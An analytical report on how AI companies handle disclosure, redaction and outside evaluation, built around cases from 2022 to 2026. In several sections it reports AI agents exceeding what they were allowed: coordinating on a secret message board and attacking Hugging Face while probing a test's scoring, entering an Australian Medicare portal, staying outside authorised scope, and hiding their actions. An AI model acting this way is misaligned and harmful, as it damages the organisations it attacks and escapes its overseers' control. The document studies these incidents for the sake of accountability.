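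On 12 September 2026, while METR was collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. METR did its study of research speed under older terms, and McCandlish described it as separate from this arrangement.

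| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the August chapter on misalignment | The internal risk report | Anything, and it could block publication | No redactions |
| Study of research speed | About 11 weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Any non-public information | Most of the best evidence removed |
| Embedded evaluation | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Only narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR is to publish its own assessments |

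Anthropic removed nothing from the review it had the power to block, probably because the review was light and contained few secrets. The company has more to lose from what reviewers write as they see more. The embedded evaluators' first reports will show how the new terms work in practice. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research don't obviously belong to any of the categories that UA.News lists, so METR should be able to publish the sort of evidence it had to leave out in November.

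Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle group of evaluators gets more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares the embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. That comparison should worry it a little, because people who share an office with those they inspect may come to see things their way. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues and superiors. The recordings, which ProPublica and *This American Life* reported on in 2014, captured examiners being deferential to the bank, although the New York Fed rejected her allegations. METR's researchers also depend on Anthropic's goodwill, whereas a bank can't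 ask its regulator to leave. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access to their models.

### Governments and the international report

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It does not certify them as safe, and it keeps some of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on a Claude model and on OpenAI's o1. But the public often learns of such tests from a short passage in the developer's system card, and the developer has an interest in what that passage says.

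The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a detailed, critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. Anyone could download those models, so the testers didn't need the company's cooperation and would not lose access by criticizing them. A government that needs a company's permission to test its models may be more careful about what it publishes.

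The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to a conventional expert committee's report. Governments commissioned it after a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the reviewers included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers consider reviewers' comments and use them "where appropriate". In describing this process, they mention no way for a reviewer to record a dissent.

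The AI report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. Contributors therefore don't have to defend sentences they dislike, but readers can't tell from the list of names what any contributor believes. The report presents disagreement as a range of possibilities, in which progress before 2030 might slow, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically. Readers can't tell whether most experts considered all three plausible or whether rival groups each backed one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and the AI report could do the same with little extra work.

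### What the law requires

Most of these documents began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers have made some of them compulsory. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the public can't obtain those summaries through a records request.

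SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a similar rule had covered the dam, an official who had read the 6 per cent estimate could hardly have said "no danger" in good faith. But the act does not require companies to take minutes or record dissent, so the text they keep for five years may include none of the arguments behind it.

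New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models, and normally have independent evaluators test those models. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office can therefore compare a company's private findings with its public statements, but the public has to rely on the office to do this.

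Companies can also separate their legal duties from their wider promises. Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking its own scaling policy isn't necessarily breaking the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework for containing nothing binding on models used internally. The same post discusses Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill, which would override significant parts of state law.

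### Employees who object

Staff may know about a disagreement among the experts long before a regulator does. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to their superiors, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously.

In its policy, Anthropic promises staff protection from retaliation and a choice of people to report to. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of such reports. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) published more detailed rules, which also let staff ask informally whether something might break the policy. The company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

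Such agreements have been an obstacle elsewhere. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice after *Vox* reported it. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and by "other suppression of dissent".

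Employees can also check redactions. At least 200 of Anthropic's staff receive the full text of each risk report and can object if the public version hides something important. Before July 2026 the policy promised the full text to everyone with ordinary clearance, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive to share that widely. The remaining readers are well informed but not neutral, since many presumably own shares in a company that planned to sell stock to the public in November 2026. An employee who thinks a redaction conceals a danger also can't explain why in public without revealing the secret.

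### How much secrecy is necessary

Some of this information should stay private. An account of exactly how a model can help with a biological weapon would be useful to anyone who wanted to build one. A detailed description of how a company monitors its models could help a thief or end up in the models' own training data. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for secrecy from the public's point of view, but a company that expected evaluators to reveal them would not give evaluators access.

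Redactions are hardest to judge when they serve both safety and profit, as McCandlish says Anthropic's did, because an outsider can't tell which reason decided the matter. It would help to know whether the company was willing to show the same passages to a regulator in confidence. That should not speed up a competitor, so a refusal would suggest another motive.

Delayed release would help protect trade secrets, which lose value as competitors catch up. Anthropic could publish the missing evidence from METR's study in two years, when the company's methods would probably be out of date. But METR found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, so by then the models would be out of date too. Outsiders could judge whether Anthropic and METR had been right, but they could not influence what the company did next. The company could prevent later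 editing by depositing the full text with a regulator on the day it publishes the redacted version.

A summary checked by an outsider is available immediately, and METR's table of missing evidence is a step towards one. Anthropic's policy goes further by asking reviewers to say whether they agree with the reasons for the redactions and whether any of the missing material bears on their disagreements with the company. Outside checking works best for questions of fact, such as whether a survey had the result the company reported. Where the evidence is ambiguous, two reviewers working separately would be better than one, because readers would learn something from whether they agreed.

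The usual reasons for redaction don't apply to the spread of opinion among a company's own experts. Suppose ten assessors estimate the chance that a model's sabotage will contribute to a catastrophe in the coming year. Nine say one in 10,000 and the tenth says one in 100. The median is one in 10,000 but the mean is about one in 900, and a company could call either of them "very low". Publishing the ten numbers without names would not reveal how the company trains its models or help a thief or a terrorist. It might alarm investors, which a company would want to avoid, but that is a poor reason to keep the numbers from the public.

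## AI cases in which private findings can be set beside public statements

AI companies rarely publish how their experts disagreed. In a few cases, enough private material has become public to compare it with what a company told its directors, a government or the public. The important facts in each case are when the company knew something, when it told anyone outside, and how the rest came out. Most of these cases date from 2026, but a similar argument had already divided OpenAI's directors in 2022.

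### OpenAI's safety approvals

OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint safety board meant to approve new products before release. In the winter of 2022, according to the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Hagey writes that nobody mentioned this test in a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors, and that an employee told one director about it in the corridor afterwards.

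Microsoft's first public account of the Indian test was also wrong. In June 2024 a company spokesman told *The New York Times* that the test had used no OpenAI models. He later corrected himself and confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within five days, and Helen Toner, one of the directors, left the board. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that his conduct did not require his removal and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full review.

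Some of the evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, testified in 2025. He confirmed he had written a memo accusing Altman of lying, and said much of his material had come from one colleague. Hagey's account also draws on people who had fallen out with Altman, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

Toner's check, however, required only a list of the safety board's decisions. If directors had routinely received that list, they could have corrected the claim about the three approvals in minutes, without publishing anything. The list would not have revealed the Indian test, because Microsoft never submitted it to the board. Someone would have had to compare the board's approvals with a list of everything the two companies had put into use to find it.

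### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

Anthropic has published ratings of the risk that its models will cause serious harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, which the company then changed in stages.

| Published | Models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
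| October 2025 | Those in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2 | Low |

In March, METR (2026) agreed with the February rating but thought several of the claims behind it were weak without more analysis. Its confidence was based partly on Opus 4.6 having already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

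The April rating was higher partly because Mythos Preview was more capable and worked with less supervision. Anthropic had also seen it misbehave to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had occasionally hidden what they were doing. The company later reissued the report with a public list of corrections.

By August Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted by The Next Web. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. In April it had kept the label even though it thought the risk had risen. Anyone who tracked only the labels would have misread both changes. Even rough numerical estimates would have shown what had changed.

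*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on the August report, explains where the uncertainty entered. Anthropic divides the risk into known misbehaviour, unknown misbehaviour that would appear in many situations, and unknown misbehaviour that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would get past its safeguards. Known misbehaviour is certain to exist, but Anthropic rates both the harm and the share that would get past its safeguards as low.

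For the unknown kinds, Anthropic relies heavily on the fact that it has not seen them and, as in February, on models being unable to hide what they are doing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had made Anthropic less confident that it would foresee severe misbehaviour. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

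Anthropic published its report with a review by Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents and messages. The review disclosed that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published without fixing them, saying it would have been worthwhile to address some of them given more time.

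This is closer to a published dissent than anything in the company's earlier reports, but readers still can't tell how many people favored each rating, or why.

The same report makes another, more serious correction. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models' help with chemical and biological weapons as "very low". In August it retroactively raised that rating to "low" because it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. Its filters against biological weapons had not been running on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

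Anthropic had another model search what people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that real harm was very unlikely, but it now expected to have other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

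Publishing the February deliberations would not have exposed this error, because the experts didn't know about the gap either. A fixed schedule for reports probably helped more, since it gave Anthropic an occasion to review its earlier answer. But the filters were running again by April, and the public did not learn about the gap until August.

A worse rating can also be a sign of honesty. The blogger thezvi thought slightly better of Anthropic after the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to admit them. His approval depends on the company not having left out something worse. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as being less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. The rating may have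 risen both because the company was candid and because the danger was greater.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, reported an intrusion into its systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its own part in the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and had been undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

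The announcement came quickly, but the account kept changing. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to help them pass a test. On 5 August, OpenAI told a security conference that its agents had coordinated on a secret message board. Three weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a 91-page one (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

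The outside investigators gave a different account of the agents' motive. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal answers. More than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

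OpenAI's report contained the more damaging facts about the company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* noted that the behaviour had emerged in May, more than two months before the incident, which in July had looked like one evaluation going wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

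A change in OpenAI's account doesn't necessarily mean it was dishonest. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that OpenAI added dated updates to its original announcement, and that the failure would have been to change the claims silently. The July announcement shows a gap between private findings and public statements only if staff already knew about the earlier signs and chose to leave them out.

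Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or when its staff became aware of the agents' behaviour, so the company's own account is the only one on those questions. They describe spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period that Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI had defined.

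Redactions also caused disagreement. The investigators stated that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had removed many important details about the main model involved. Both can be right, because the investigators' conclusions were about the agents' behaviour, while Hawley wanted to know what the company had built and when it learned of the trouble. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

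On 9 September Hawley opened a Senate inquiry. He accused OpenAI of continuing the evaluations despite knowing that the agents were misbehaving, and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. METR has since argued for independent investigations with deep access, which would trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

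The agents left a detailed record of their conversations. Hawley's accusation depends on what OpenAI's staff said when they saw the warning signs, and nobody has published a comparable record of that. If staff discussed the signs and decided to carry on, dated notes of that decision would show who knew what. If nobody recognised the signs as a problem, there was no deliberation to publish, and the remedy would have been better monitoring.

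### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its older records for similar behaviour. It found that in June an agent it had asked to research medical spending had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are counted from 19 June, Australian time.

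| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |
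| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of emails and texts | 157 |

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some delay before going public was reasonable, because announcing the weakness while the portal was still online could have invited others to use it, but that risk did not justify failing to tell the agency privately. The agency took the portal offline within five days of the email, so OpenAI's 29-day wait left the weakness open about a month longer than necessary.

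The wording also changed between the private email and the public statements. In the email, OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. Its spokesperson later told Information Age that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names" (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). That was true, but it left out the program files and the test file. Both versions included the most important reassurance, that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records.

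The government's message was closer to its private advice. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, wanted to reassure Australians that "the impact of this incident is relatively minor", and an internal submission to the responsible minister had called it "low impact". But he also said that the Medicare system had "not been in any way compromised". This matched the advice if he meant the system that holds patients' records, but it would have misled anyone who thought he meant the statistics portal, where the agent had written a file.

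The released messages show officials thinking about publicity as well as security. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek a promise from OpenAI to make nothing public "without mutual agreement". The next day someone in the minister's office suggested involving Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Expecting questions seems to have made this official share information sooner, as supporters of accountability hope it will.

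On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to appear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The government was considering a requirement for companies to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

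A rule requiring OpenAI to notify the affected agency within days of logging an incident would have changed this case more than any published minutes. Parliament's request for documents then let outsiders check the government's account as well as the company's, which the notification rule could not have done.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying the story, said that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

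Here the private finding seems to have changed the company's decision, and it contradicts no earlier reassurance about the model. But routine publication can miss findings like this one, because companies publish system cards when they release models, and a model held back because of poor test results may never get one. The public then has to rely on press reports for the results that most worried the company, and can't check those reports against the tests.

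Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2 either, but described it in the August risk report because staff were using it heavily. Readers learned what the company thought of the model without a leak. If OpenAI's staff had used GPT-6.1 Astra internally, the public could have learned about the model's failures from a similar report, whether or not the company ever sold it.

### Which cases come to light

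Comparing how long each finding took to reach the public, and by what route, shows how little depended on routine publication.

| Finding | Time before the public learned | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test in India | About 18 months | An employee, then journalists |
| Anthropic's missing filters | About four months after the filters were running | A scheduled risk report |
| OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack | About a day | The victim's report and OpenAI's own inquiry |
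| The earlier warning signs at OpenAI | Two months or more | OpenAI's report after the attack |
| The Medicare access | 43 days after OpenAI logged it | A search prompted by the attack |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | Not known | A newspaper |

Only the missing filters became public through a document that the company would have published anyway. Even Anthropic's misalignment rating, in the same document, changed because of incidents elsewhere. As thezvi pointed out, Anthropic also looked back only after OpenAI's trouble prompted it to, and then discovered three cases of its own models breaking into real organisations' systems.

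The number of incidents a company admits depends on how hard it has searched. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its old records. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites, which is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI.

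Suppose one company has 200 incidents, finds half of them and discloses all it finds. Another has 400, finds a tenth and discloses half of those. The public hears of 100 incidents at the first company and 20 at the second, although the second had twice as many. A law that punished companies in proportion to the incidents they disclosed would penalise the first five times as heavily and give both a reason to stop searching. To compare them fairly, outsiders would need to know how much of its records each company had searched, and how often its search method caught incidents that testers had planted in those records.
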